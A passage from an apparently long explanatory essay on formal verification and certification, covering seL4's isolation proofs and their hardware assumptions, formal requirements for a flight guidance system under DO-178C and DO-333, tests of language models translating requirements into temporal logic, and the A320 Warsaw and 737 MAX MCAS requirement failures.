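Haigh and Young's repair deletes an action only if no permitted flow carried its effect onward. The procedure works backward through the sequence with a set of domains that at first contains only Black. If an action's domain may interfere with some domain in the set, the procedure keeps the action and adds its domain to the set. Otherwise it deletes the action. If Red hands over message 1, Crypto encrypts it, and Red then hands over message 2, the procedure deletes message 2 but keeps the encryption and message 1.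 Black must therefore see the same thing whether or not Red handed over message 2.

This definition does not require Crypto to encrypt anything, and Rushby treats Crypto's required behavior as a separate specification. Rushby also proves that the transitive policies are exactly the military's multilevel policies, so the rules for classified documents are a special case.

### Three proofs about one kernel

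seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that runs with full control of the processor. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4* (2013), add a proof about information flow to two earlier proofs, and each relies on the ones before it.

The oldest is functional correctness. An abstract specification of 4,970 lines, written for the proof assistant Isabelle, describes what the kernel does in response to each system call or other event. The C code refines this specification, which means:

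*for every starting state and every sequence of events, whatever the C code can do is among the things the specification allows*

Much of the labor went into showing that certain facts about the kernel's data always hold.

The proof of integrity and authority confinement came in 2011. seL4 controls access through capabilities, which are permission tokens that the kernel stores and programs cannot forge. An access-control graph summarizes them. Its nodes are the partitions, and its edges are kinds of authority, such as reading, writing or sending a signal. In the example, Flight may read and write its own memory and send signals to Camera, while Camera may read from Flight. Integrity means that a running partition changes only what the graph allows. Authority confinement means that no partition acquires authority that is missing from the graph. This holds only if the graph does not let one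 partition pass capabilities to another.

The information-flow proof first computes a flow policy from the graph. For each partition, it collects everything that the partition can learn about directly. Flight's collection contains only Flight, and Camera's contains Camera and Flight. One partition may then send information to another if it can affect anything in the other's collection. Flight can affect itself and is in Camera's collection, so information may flow from Flight to Camera. Camera can read from Flight but cannot change it, so no information may flow back.

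The team did not use the purge definition. seL4, when configured for separation, runs the partitions on a fixed schedule that everyone is allowed to know, so there is no point in hiding that a partition ran. The property they proved, nonleakage, hides what it did. Its single-step form is:

*Take two states that look the same to partition p and to the scheduler. If the running partition may send to p, the states must also look the same to the running partition. Then, after one step from each, they still look the same to p.*

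Let p be Flight, and suppose two states differ only in Camera's private memory. Camera may behave quite differently when it runs from each state, but Flight's contents must be identical afterward.

The team proved isolation for the abstract specification, then used the correctness proof to transfer it to the 8,830 lines of C. Ordinary refinement can break security, which the tutorial *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* describes as a well-known difficulty. Suppose a specification lets the kernel return any free slot when a program asks for one. The C code could return an even-numbered slot when another partition's secret bit is 0 and an odd-numbered slot when it is 1. This code would meet the specification but leak the bit. The team had to remove every such choice that a program could observe, which took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months.

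The proof work uncovered leaks that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. The kernel destroys an object when someone deletes the last capability to it, so a partition deleting its own capability could find out whether another partition still held one. The team required the system to be set up with a spare copy of each shared capability where no partition can reach it, so that no partition ever deletes the last one. They similarly required that no partition receive device interrupts. Apart from one minor simplification, the only change to the C code was a new scheduler.

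### Who draws the graph

The theorem holds for any graph that meets its conditions, including one in which Camera may write to Flight's memory. In that case information may flow both ways, and the theorem guarantees very little. A coarse graph also weakens the result. Camera needs only one page of Flight's memory, but the edge covers all of Flight, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the rest stays private from Camera.

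At startup the kernel gives all authority to one initial program, which creates the partitions, hands out capabilities and then destroys itself. The theorem applies from that point on, so the graph comes from whoever designs the set-up. On the HACMS quadcopter this was the air team, which put the camera in a separate compartment. Fisher and colleagues report that Boeing's researchers configured the helicopter's software in a similar way. The engineers designed the graph themselves rather than getting it from a customer or regulation. They decided, for example, that the helicopter's camera should be able to influence the flight.

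*What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, a talk by Andronick, warns seL4 users that a verified kernel does not by itself give them a system that enforces isolation. Potts, Bourquin and colleagues (2014), in *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels*, a paper by General Dynamics and the Australian laboratory behind seL4, list what else a whole system needs:

- a proof that the set-up creates the intended components with only the intended authority
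- proofs about the trusted components
- a proof that the untrusted ones can do anything at all without breaking the desired property

For one 32-bit Arm configuration, the set-up program has a proof connecting the running system to the engineers' description, but the engineers still have to get that description right. Goguen and Meseguer divided the work similarly in 1982. They wanted people to find out what a community needs, express it formally, model the system, and verify the model, and they regarded only the verification as purely mathematical.

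### What the theorem assumes

Murray and colleagues give three reasons why published security proofs fail in practice: the proof has an error, its assumptions are unrealistic, or the property was too weak. A machine-checked proof practically rules out errors, which leaves the assumptions and the property. In 2013 the main assumptions were these:

| Assumption | Why it matters |
| --- | --- |
| The processor behaves as the formal model predicts | A faulty or tampered chip falls outside the proof |
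| About 450 lines of assembly code are correct | They include the code that switches between programs and manages the caches |
| The boot code leaves the kernel in a sound state | Every later step builds on that state |
| The compiler and linker translate the C faithfully | The proof is about C, but the processor runs machine code |
| No device reads or writes memory directly | A network chip with such access could overwrite the kernel |
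| Partitions receive no device interrupts | Drivers must keep checking their devices instead |
| Channels between partitions stay in place | Removing one would send a signal to both ends |

For some processors, the seL4 proofs no longer assume that the compiler is correct. Heiser (2026), who works on seL4, explains that separate tools prove that the machine code means the same as the C code covered by the correctness proof.

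Most of the other assumptions remain. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs leave out about 1,200 lines of boot code, and devices with direct memory access must either be absent or have verified drivers. The proof covers virtual memory, the hardware mechanism that keeps programs apart, but the list of conditions for the kernel's own memory accesses depends partly on human judgment: "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions".

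Some of these conditions are hard to meet on an aircraft. Cameras and network devices often write directly to memory because it is fast. Many processors have a unit that restricts where a device may write, but seL4's *Verified Configurations* reports that no verified configuration takes this unit into account.

### Leaks through time

The 2013 model represents time only as a sequence of timer ticks, without recording how long anything takes between them. Murray and colleagues state that the proof does not cover timing channels, in which one program learns about another by measuring delays. The kernel itself had one such channel. If a partition made a system call just before its turn ended, the kernel would finish the call before switching, so the next partition started late. Heiser (2022), in *seL4 Research Update*, notes that delays can reveal a secret and can also make a critical program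 miss a deadline. The missed deadline may well be worse for Flight.

Processor caches are harder to deal with. A cache keeps recently used data close to the processor, and programs share it. Suppose the policy allows nothing to flow from Crypto, a partition that holds the aircraft's keys, to Camera. An attacker who controls Camera can proceed as follows:

1. Camera fills the cache with its own data.
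2. Crypto takes its turn and decrypts a message. Which parts of memory it reads depends on the key, and those reads push some of Camera's data out of the cache.
3. Camera reads its own data again and times each read. The slow reads show which parts of the cache Crypto used, and so reveal something about the key.

Camera has read only its own memory, and every step agrees with the formal model. In January 2018, researchers published two attacks, Meltdown and Spectre, that made this kind of leak much more serious. Processors run instructions early, on a guess, and discard the results if the guess was wrong, but the discarded work still leaves traces in the cache. With Meltdown, an ordinary program on many Intel chips could use these traces to read the operating system's memory. The discarded values never appeared in a register, so a model of registers and memory would not have captured the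 leak.

seL4's list of assumptions includes one that the hardware model captures every information channel, followed by the sentence "We know this not to be the case." This assumption affects only confidentiality. The proofs of correctness and integrity don't need it, so a cache attack does not let camera software overwrite the flight software. But an attacker who steals the keys through the cache can simply send valid commands.

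In 2013 Murray and colleagues argued that timing channels on ordinary hardware could at best be made slower. Later work aims for time protection, meaning that no timing leaks occur through caches and similar hidden state in the processor. According to *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026), the effort to prove time protection for seL4 relies entirely on a new contract between hardware and software. The kernel can clear or divide the hidden state only if the processor provides a way to do so, and the proof can succeed only if the processor meets its part of the contract.

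Partitions that communicate add a further problem. A one-way channel, such as the one from Flight to Camera, also carries information back if Flight can detect by timing when Camera picks up a message. In a September talk, *Where are we with Time Protection?*, Sison (2026) presented new mechanisms meant to prevent this, which had yet to be formally verified.

### Where the proofs stand in 2026

Researchers have to redo much of the proof for each type of processor. The table combines the project's lists with the latest news from Proofcraft, a company that maintains and extends the proofs.

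| Processor | C code meets the specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Machine code matches the C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 | Not listed |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

The entries apply to particular configurations. For example, 32-bit Arm with hardware support for virtual machines has only the correctness proof. Proofcraft (2026) completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and has begun work on system set-up for the same architecture.

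In June 2026 Proofcraft also announced that it had verified a RISC-V version of the kernel with a new scheduling model for real-time systems. HACMS researchers had added real-time extensions to seL4 on the quadcopter during Phase 3, which ended in 2017. Proofs often arrive years after a vehicle needs a feature, or cover a different chip.

### How hard this specification was to write

Isolation was easier to specify than a drone's fence, mainly because noninterference is defined in terms of things inside the machine that the kernel controls: memory pages, registers, capabilities and a schedule. The proof about the fence needed numbers for wind and sensor error, but nobody had to run flight tests to find out whether "Camera may not change Flight's memory" means what it should. The same theorem also applies to a helicopter, a phone or a satellite, because everything specific to one system is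 in the graph. Physical time is the one part of the outside world that affects isolation, and the theorem did not fully cover it.

Fisher and colleagues write that stating what it means for a microkernel to be correct "cannot be done concisely", whereas a compiler's correctness can be stated in one sentence. The abstract specification of seL4 supports their claim, since it is more than half as long as the C code.

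Their remark is about functional correctness, which covers everything the kernel does. Isolation concerns only what can affect what, and it can be stated in a sentence. Potts and colleagues put the cost of the correctness proof at $362 per line of code and that of the security proofs at $78. But the isolation theorem depends on the abstract specification to define terms such as "state" and "step", and without the correctness proof it would not apply to the C code. Potts and colleagues also point out that proving high-level properties of a specification raises confidence that it describes what people expected. For seL4, the work on isolation exposed the problem with deleted objects.

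The history of the definition provides a better objection. Goguen and Meseguer wrote that security policies are in general "very simple", but their first treatment of intransitive policies was wrong, as they recognized in their next paper. Haigh and Young found the right definition, but Rushby argues that their method for proving that a system meets it was unsound or nearly useless. In *Security Models and Information Flow*, McLean calls the treatment of cause and effect in such models "very tricky". It took about 30 years to get from Goguen and Meseguer's 1982 paper to a proof about a general-purpose kernel's C code.

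Still, researchers could find these mistakes with pencil and paper. Rushby's test case is a machine with three registers. Domain U sets register u to 1, V sets v to 2, W puts their sum into x, and X prints x. U and V may pass information to X only through W, and this machine complies. In a faulty variant, X prints the sum of u and v directly. The correct machine fails Haigh and Young's conditions unless X's view is expanded to include u and v, and it is then hard to see how the conditions could rule out the faulty machine. Pencil-and-paper reasoning could not reveal that a fence is in the wrong place or that the wind is stronger than the engineers assumed.

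Validation of the long specification remains unfinished. According to seL4's summary of its proofs, the proved properties may not capture everything users expect of the kernel. Sison describes a long-standing gap between the kernel's formal specification and what developers of verified programs would need to rely on. For instance, an engineer who wants to prove an aircraft's authentication component correct still lacks a suitable formal description of the system calls the component makes.

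## Certification requirements for a flight guidance system

A kernel can protect an autopilot from the camera software next to it, but the autopilot may still steer the aircraft badly, so someone also has to write requirements for how the aircraft should fly. Civil aviation guidelines describe how to derive the requirements for a single program from the accidents engineers want to prevent. Rockwell Collins, which later led the HACMS air team, worked through this process for a flight guidance system with NASA and the University of Minnesota.

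A flight guidance system compares an aircraft's position, speed and attitude with the values the pilots want, and computes pitch and roll commands to reduce the difference. The commands appear as cues on the pilots' displays, and the autopilot follows them when the pilots engage it. Flight control laws compute these commands, and the mode logic selects which laws are in use. In Heading Select mode, for example, the aircraft holds a compass heading the pilot has chosen. The system has two copies, one on each side of the aircraft. In most modes one copy is active and the other mirrors it as a backup.

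*Flight Guidance System Requirements Specification* (Miller, Tribble and colleagues, 2003) describes a flight guidance system typical of regional jets, though the system was never a product. Miller and colleagues left out features such as recovery from failed sensors and did not claim that the specification was accurate or complete.

### Where "one in a billion" comes from

US rules for large aircraft, and the largely identical European ones, require that the worse the effect of a failure, the less likely it must be. The table's categories and rates come from *Software Safety Analysis of a Flight Guidance System* (Tribble, Miller and Lempia, 2004). The last column, from *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011), gives the number of objectives in DO-178B, the 1992 predecessor of DO-178C.

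| Failure condition | Typical effect | Acceptable rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic | Prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion | A | 66 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 65 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C | 57 |
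| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | 1 in 1,000 | D | 28 |
| No effect | Inconvenience at most | No limit | E | 0 |

MIL-STD-882, the US military's standard for system safety, has matching categories, from I for catastrophic to IV for minor.

The US regulation requires only that catastrophic failures be "extremely improbable". The number comes from an advisory circular, which offers it as an aid to engineering judgment. Rushby gives a calculation that leads to it. Suppose a manufacturer builds 100 aircraft of one type, and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 33 years. Together they fly about 10 million hours. Suppose also that each aircraft has 10 systems, each with 10 ways to fail catastrophically, which makes 100 in all. If the whole fleet should suffer no more than about one such failure in its lifetime, each has to be rarer than:

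*1 ÷ (10,000,000 hours × 100 failure conditions) = 1 in 1 billion per hour*

The accident record leads to the same figure. The previous generation of aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them. Dividing that tenth among 100 failure conditions gives one in a billion per flight hour for each.

Fleets now fly more hours than the original calculation was based on. If an aircraft type flew 100 million hours and all 100 failure conditions occurred at the permitted rate, it would have about ten catastrophic failures. Regulators have kept the rate because it is widely accepted and because aircraft have done better than the assumptions behind it.

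### From a hazard to a formula

Two guidelines cover the steps from hazards to software requirements. ARP4761 describes the safety assessment. ARP4754A describes how to develop the aircraft and its systems using the results. Their publisher, SAE International, revised both in December 2023 as ARP4761A and ARP4754B. For the flight guidance system, the steps look like this:

1. Engineers start with hazards to the whole aircraft, such as loss of control.
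2. They list the functions of each system and ask what happens if a function is lost, works wrongly, or acts when it should not. One hazard of the flight guidance system is incorrect guidance.
3. They rate how severe the hazard is, which sets the software level.
4. They draw a fault tree, which works backward from the hazard to possible causes. They also work forward from possible errors to their effects. An error in the mode selection logic, for instance, could put the wrong control law in charge.
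5. They state a property that excludes the error. Two modes that exclude each other must never be active together, and there must be an active mode whenever the system needs one.
6. They write the property in logic.

Among the modes that control roll are Heading Select and Navigation, which follows a navigation signal. With simplified names, the formula for this pair is:

*AG not (HeadingSelectActive and NavigationActive)*

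"AG" means "in every state the system can reach". Similar formulas cover the other pairs. The formula refers only to modes, which the software controls, so a program can satisfy it directly. The fault tree connects two active modes to an aircraft being off course, and that connection is the engineers' informal argument.

Tribble and colleagues rated the system at Level C, the level for "major" failures. They reasoned that a failure of the mode logic could at most select the wrong control law. The aircraft would then depart from its planned path, and the crew would notice and correct it with little effort. The rating therefore depends on an environmental assumption about pilots, which there is some reason to doubt. *Proving the Shalls* (Miller, Tribble and Heimdahl, 2003) cites many studies of mode confusion, in which pilots believe the automation is in one mode when it is in another. A confused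 crew may be slow to notice that the aircraft has left its path.

### Turning 281 English sentences into logic

Engineers usually write avionics requirements as English sentences containing "shall". Miller and colleagues started with a list of these because they wanted a method that fit existing practice. They then modeled the mode logic in RSML-e, a language for describing systems as sets of states and the transitions between them. The model had 41 input variables, 16 state machines, 122 definitions and 29 outputs, and was about 160 pages long. They could run it on inputs and watch how it behaved.

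The list and the model describe the same system in different ways. Each "shall" states one property, while the model determines the output for every input. To compare them, the Minnesota researchers built a translator from RSML-e to NuSMV, a model checker, which is a program that explores every state a model can reach. The team translated the English sentences into logic by hand, most of them in a few minutes each. One of the sentences concerns the steering cues on the pilot's display. If the cues on this side of the aircraft are off, they "shall be displayed when the AP is engaged", where "AP" is the autopilot. The formula, with simplified names, is:

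*AG ((not CuesOn and not AutopilotEngaged) → AX (AutopilotEngaged → CuesOn))*

"AX" means "in every possible next state". So if the cues and the autopilot are both off, and the autopilot is engaged in the next step, the cues must also be on in that step.

The English has another possible reading, that the cues must be on whenever the autopilot is engaged:

*AG (AutopilotEngaged → CuesOn)*

Unlike the first formula, this one would forbid a pilot from switching the cues off while the autopilot is flying. Someone who knows how pilots use the system has to choose between them, because a proof will succeed for whichever formula the model satisfies.

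All 281 properties were written using only two patterns, one for conditions that hold in every state and one for what may happen from one state to the next. NuSMV checked all of them in less than an hour on an ordinary computer of the time.

The checks found errors that simulation had missed. One requirement was that Heading Select mode be selected when the pilot presses its switch. NuSMV found two counterexamples. A second event arriving at the same moment could take precedence over the switch, and the inactive side ignored the switch. The team rewrote the requirement to apply only if the side is active and "no higher priority event occurs at the same time".

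The engineers already knew about the inactive side, so that clarification probably added little. Simultaneous events were a more serious problem because some combinations drove the model into unsafe states, including states with two modes active or none. Up to 21 relevant inputs could change in a single step. The team gave each event a priority and let the model act only on the most important one, except where the order made no difference. It then reran all the checks.

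When a property fails, a model checker shows only that the property and the model disagree, so someone has to decide which is wrong. For Heading Select the team changed the English to fit the model, and for the unsafe states it changed the model. The team faced the same choice when it used PVS, a proof assistant, to look for pilot inputs that have no visible effect. It could not prove that the switch for the steering cues always works, because the system ignores the switch if the aircraft is flying too fast and the cues are already on. The proof succeeded after the team added this case as an exception, but PVS could not determine whether a pilot would want the switch to work that way.

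Before any proof began, building the model also led the team to correct some sentences that were wrong and reorganize many others. For example, the original list mixed the conditions for showing the cues with the conditions for showing the names of the active modes, and the team separated them. *An introduction to requirements capture using PVS*, a NASA paper, describes a similar experience with a simplified autopilot, where translating the English requirements into logic exposed deficiencies in them.

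The proofs leave out some of the arithmetic. A model checker can't handle many numerical variables, so the team moved comparisons, such as whether the altitude is above the selected altitude plus a margin, out of the model and supplied the results as yes-or-no inputs, so an error in the margin would not affect any of the 281 proofs.

Rockwell Collins later applied formal verification to the mode logic of the FCS 5000 flight control system, according to *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods*. *Software Model Checking Takes Off* (Miller, Whalen and Cofer, 2010) describes three uses of model checking in industrial systems.

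### What a proof can replace in certification

DO-178C applies once the development process has assigned requirements to software. Engineers use the system requirements to write high-level requirements, which describe what the software must do. They then use those to write low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to code from. The Heading Select sentence could serve as a high-level requirement. An invented low-level requirement for it might read "in each cycle, if the switch flag is set and no event with a higher priority is pending, set the lateral mode to HDG".

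Some requirements first appear during software design and don't trace to any higher-level requirement. DO-178C calls these "derived", and engineers have to submit them to the safety assessment because it hasn't covered them yet.

Engineers check each layer against the one above through reviews and analysis, and they test the finished code. Before DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, a company that wanted to use a proof instead had to argue that the proof met the intent of the objective it replaced, and Rushby notes that the guidelines mostly did not state that intent. DO-333 lets applicants get credit for formal methods without that justification, as *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* explains.

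Brown, Delseny and colleagues, in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, described the supplement in 2010, while they were helping to draft it. In outline:

| Task | What formal analysis may do | What it leaves to people or tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check requirements, design and source code for accuracy, consistency and agreement with the layer above | Replace reviews, if both layers are in a formal notation | Deciding whether a derived requirement is correct and needed |
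| Translate an English requirement into logic | Nothing by itself | Showing that the formula is a conservative version of the English |
| Show that the executable code meets its requirements | Replace some tests, for example of running time and memory use | Other tests, which remain mandatory |
| Show that verification has covered enough | Replace measurements of how much of the code the tests ran | Finding code that never runs |

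A proof about source code counts toward the executable only if the applicant shows that compilation preserves the property. The analysis method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it may be false. A formula is conservative if the English requirement holds whenever the formula holds.

DO-333 tells an applicant how to use proof on existing requirements but does not supply any. Brown and colleagues observe that proofs do not guarantee that engineers have remembered every requirement. To reduce the risk, the draft asked applicants to show that the requirements specify an output for every input condition and an input condition for every output. That check would find a missing case among the flight guidance system's 41 inputs, but the requirements could still pass if the designers had overlooked a 42nd input that matters.

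*Formal methods case studies for DO-333* (Cofer and Miller, 2014) returns to a two-channel flight guidance system to show what the evidence might look like, using theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation. Theorem proving can be used with very large or infinite sets of states, which are difficult for model checking. Abstract interpretation analyzes a simplified version of a program that includes everything the real one could do, and it suits general properties of code, such as a limit on memory use.

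The techniques also differ in what they can express. In the earlier study, the team wanted the pilots' displays to differ between any two states with different modes. This property compares two states that need not be connected in time, and the team could not write it in NuSMV's logic, though PVS could express it.

According to NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies*, the three examples were meant to show which evidence could meet DO-178C's verification objectives, and they do not amount to a complete certification effort. A company would generally also have to qualify its proof tools, which means showing that they are dependable. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* reports that such tools had rarely been qualified, and NASA funded a study from 2014 to 2016 to find out whether qualifying them was feasible.

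### Correct software and safe software

DO-178C contains dozens of objectives but does not explain why meeting them makes an aircraft safe. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, reconstructed the missing argument for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Its conclusion is that "the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety". For Level D software, three claims support it:

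- The high-level requirements properly refine the system requirements.
- The executable code satisfies the high-level requirements.
- There is good reason for confidence in both, because the developers planned the work, controlled changes, assured quality and checked their own verification.

Level C adds low-level requirements and the software's architecture between the high-level requirements and the code. Level B adds independence, meaning that people other than the developers perform some of the checks. Level A requires even more rigorous verification.

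All of these claims are about correctness, as Rushby's reading of DO-178C would suggest, and none of them mentions a hazard. They imply safety only if the system requirements given to the software already include everything safety demands, which DO-178C does not establish. One of Holloway and Graydon's main observations is that the guidelines place "foundational reliance" on a separate safety process and on the system requirements.

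Suppose the hazard assessment had overlooked the possibility of two modes being active at once. Neither the system requirements nor the software requirements derived from them would forbid it. The developers could then meet every Level A objective with software that sometimes activates two modes. Someone might still notice the problem during design and raise it, but the developers could meet the objectives even if no one did.

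The division of labor lets each group do its part well, since the people who know what a wrong steering command does to an aircraft are seldom the people who check code. It also explains why a proof fits so easily into DO-178C, which was already concerned with agreement between documents.

The safety assessment sets a failure rate, such as one failure in a billion hours, but the objectives for software at that level only require more evidence that it is correct. To connect the two, Rushby distinguishes correct software, which meets its written requirements, from perfect software, which meets the requirements it should have had and therefore never causes a safety failure. Assessors can then multiply the chance that the software is imperfect by the chance that imperfect software fails, as they would for a whole system.

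Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect and demand extensive testing to bound the probability that it will fail. Aircraft certification assumes that imperfect software will fail, so the probability that the software is imperfect must be no more than one in a billion.

Rushby doubts that DO-178B achieves this. Judging from incidents in service, the failure rate of recent software may be around one in 10 million hours or worse. If the extensive testing of whole aircraft accounts for a factor of 1,000, the guidelines themselves reduce the chance of imperfection only to about one in 10,000. Rushby presents these as rough estimates. Since the known failures in flight trace back to requirements, Rushby suspects that the weak point is the handover from ARP4754A to DO-178B, which more proof of the code would not improve.

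### Machine translation of requirements into logic

Few people know both avionics and the temporal logic used in the flight guidance formulas. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets engineers write requirements in FRETish, a restricted form of English that the tool can turn into formulas. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) identifies manual work at every major stage of NASA's process, from rewriting the original requirements in FRETish to linking their terms to program variables.

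Several groups have tested whether language models can translate the English directly:

- Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, used 112 requirements from two aerospace systems.
- Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements*, used 76 requirements for software that helps a satellite find the Sun when it has lost its orientation.
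- Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six models 15 requirements from public documents, five times each, and judged all 450 formulas by hand.
- *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) presents a benchmark of 1,475 formulas, each with four English versions.
- *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) tests whether models can write formulas using the variable names they are given.

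| Study | Model | Correct with a simple prompt | Correct with more help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ma and colleagues (2025) | GPT-4o | 44% | 88%, with a structured intermediate step |
| Ma and colleagues (2026) | GPT-4o | 36% | 88%, with a data dictionary and sentence templates |
| Newcomb and Ochoa | Six models, including GPT 5.2 | 63% to 83% | 87% to 93%, counting the best of five attempts |
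| *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control* | GPT-5.5 | 63% | 67%, with examples in the prompt |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | GPT-4o | 8% | 15%, with examples in the prompt |

Newer models have replaced all of these, so error rates today are probably lower. The rows also aren't comparable, since the requirements and scoring differ.

Some errors come from missing information that a better model can't supply. One satellite requirement refers to angular rates that stay below 0.15 degrees per second for 44.8 seconds. The software represents this condition with a counter named dwCount, a link documented only in the project's interface tables. The team built a dictionary of such terms, which aerospace engineers reviewed. Without the dictionary, the number of correct formulas fell from 67 to 53, and without the templates it fell to 41. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural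 Language* (2025) reports a similar gain from translating into FRETish before translating into logic.

Other errors are logical. In the test by Newcomb and Ochoa, one requirement allows an operator to override an automatic setting except under two conditions, called EMCON and HERO. The six models got it right on only 17 percent of attempts. A typical wrong answer was:

*always: if automatic selection is active, and neither EMCON nor HERO is, then override is permitted in the next step*

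The formula is also satisfied by a system that permits the override during EMCON, which the requirement was meant to prevent. When EMCON is active, the "if" part is false, and logic counts an "if-then" statement with a false first part as true. The requirement needs a second formula stating that override is not permitted while either condition holds.

Formulas that are too weak are a more serious problem than the percentages suggest, because the proof succeeds and nobody has a reason to look again. When a formula is too strong, the proof fails and an engineer investigates, as happened with Heading Select. Newcomb and Ochoa counted 23 formulas that could be true when the system violated the requirement, and 32 that left out part of the requirement. DO-333's condition that a formula be conservative is meant to prevent such errors, and it applies equally to formulas written by people.

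Sometimes an English requirement has no single correct translation into a formula. One of the 112 aerospace requirements calls for a heading adjustment "as soon as possible" after a command. GPT-4o translated this as "eventually", which would permit any delay, while the experts wanted "in the next step". Only someone who knows the control system could tell which was meant. The experts compared every formula with its requirement and found 13 wrong. They then corrected all 13 within ten minutes, using editable diagrams of the language model's structured version of each requirement.

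## Software that met the wrong requirement

A model checker can show that a requirement disagrees with a model, as it did for the flight guidance system. But if the requirement, the model and the code all agree and depend on the same false assumption about the world, every check succeeds. Investigators documented this kind of error after a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the runway at Warsaw in 1993, and after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019.

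### The A320's test for being on the ground

A landing airliner slows down mainly with ground spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. Ground spoilers are panels on top of the wings that rise to destroy lift and put the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forward. Spoilers or reversers that deploy fully in flight can cause a crash, so the requirement is roughly that they work on the ground and never in the air.

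The software has no sensor for "on the ground", so the designers had to define it using things the software could detect. The official Polish accident report, which Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld (1996) transcribed, gives the conditions:

- **Spoilers** extend if both main landing gear legs carry at least 6,300 kilograms, enough to compress their shock absorbers, or if the wheels on both legs turn faster than 72 knots.
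- **Reversers** deploy only if both shock absorbers compress.
- **Wheel brakes**, in their primary mode, work once the wheels on both legs reach 80 percent of a reference speed.

The environmental assumption was that an aircraft on the runway would soon put weight on both landing gear legs or spin up both sets of wheels. Requiring weight on both legs presumably guards against a single faulty switch that signals a landing while the aircraft is still in the air.

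On September 14, 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904 approached Warsaw in heavy rain. The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and flew about 20 knots faster than normal, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. The wind had become a tailwind well above the aircraft's 10-knot limit. The pilot banked against the crosswind, and the right landing gear touched down 770 meters along the 2,800-meter runway. The left landing gear touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 meters.

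The spoilers and reversers started to deploy only then, and the wheel brakes took hold about four seconds later. The pilots had been trying to brake since the first touchdown. They could not override the conditions on the spoilers and reversers, though a cockpit switch would have put the wheel brakes into an alternate mode that did not depend on wheel speed. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment. The crash killed one of the pilots and a passenger, and 68 people survived.

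A rough calculation suggests that the nine seconds mattered. The Polish report puts the average deceleration at about 2.1 meters per second squared. At that rate, the distance needed to stop from the speed at first touchdown is:

*(87.5 meters per second)² ÷ (2 × 2.1) = about 1,820 meters*

The aircraft had 2,030 meters of runway left at that point. When the left leg touched down, it needed about 1,490 meters to stop and had 1,275. The margin at the earlier point was thin because tires grip a wet runway less well at high speed.

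The investigators named the crew's decisions as the cause. The cockpit displays showed the tailwind, and the pilots could still have broken off the landing. The investigators listed the braking logic as a factor in the crew's actions, along with a manual that gave too little information about how much a fast landing increases the stopping distance. They did not recommend a change to the landing conditions. The Independent reported that early findings had described the problem as previously unknown and that other manufacturers' airliners also used the system.

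### MCAS and the three-second pilot

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes the original design in NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). In outline, its rule was:

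*If the autopilot is off, the flaps are up and the measured angle of attack is above a threshold, move the nose down. If the pilots trim it back and the measured angle is still too high, do so again after five seconds.*

A high reading from one of the aircraft's two sensors was enough to trigger it.

Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", the category that allows about one occurrence in 100,000 flight hours. Rushby notes that no single failure is allowed to produce a catastrophic condition, so a "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out a design that one bad sensor could trigger. The "major" rating also meant MCAS did not undergo a more rigorous analysis that could have exposed the problems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

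The rating depended on what pilots would do. Boeing told the NTSB that it had assumed, among other things, that:

- pilots readily recognize an uncommanded movement and can counter it with the normal controls
- countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength
- pilots act immediately to relieve the force on the control column
- pilots follow the procedures they have memorized

ThePrint reports the timing as one second to recognize the failure and three more to react. The four assumptions, which Boeing made for all its models, agreed with US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance. The flight guidance system's "major" rating also depended on the crew noticing and correcting the error.

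Boeing tested its assumptions with pilots in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, but it didn't simulate the sensor failure that might trigger MCAS. A false angle-of-attack reading also sets off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The crews in the accidents therefore had several problems to recognize at once, while the test pilots had only one.

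Boeing told the NTSB that the tests included MCAS moving the stabilizer as far as it could. But Indonesia's investigators found that Boeing had considered only a three-second activation and no repeated ones, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019).

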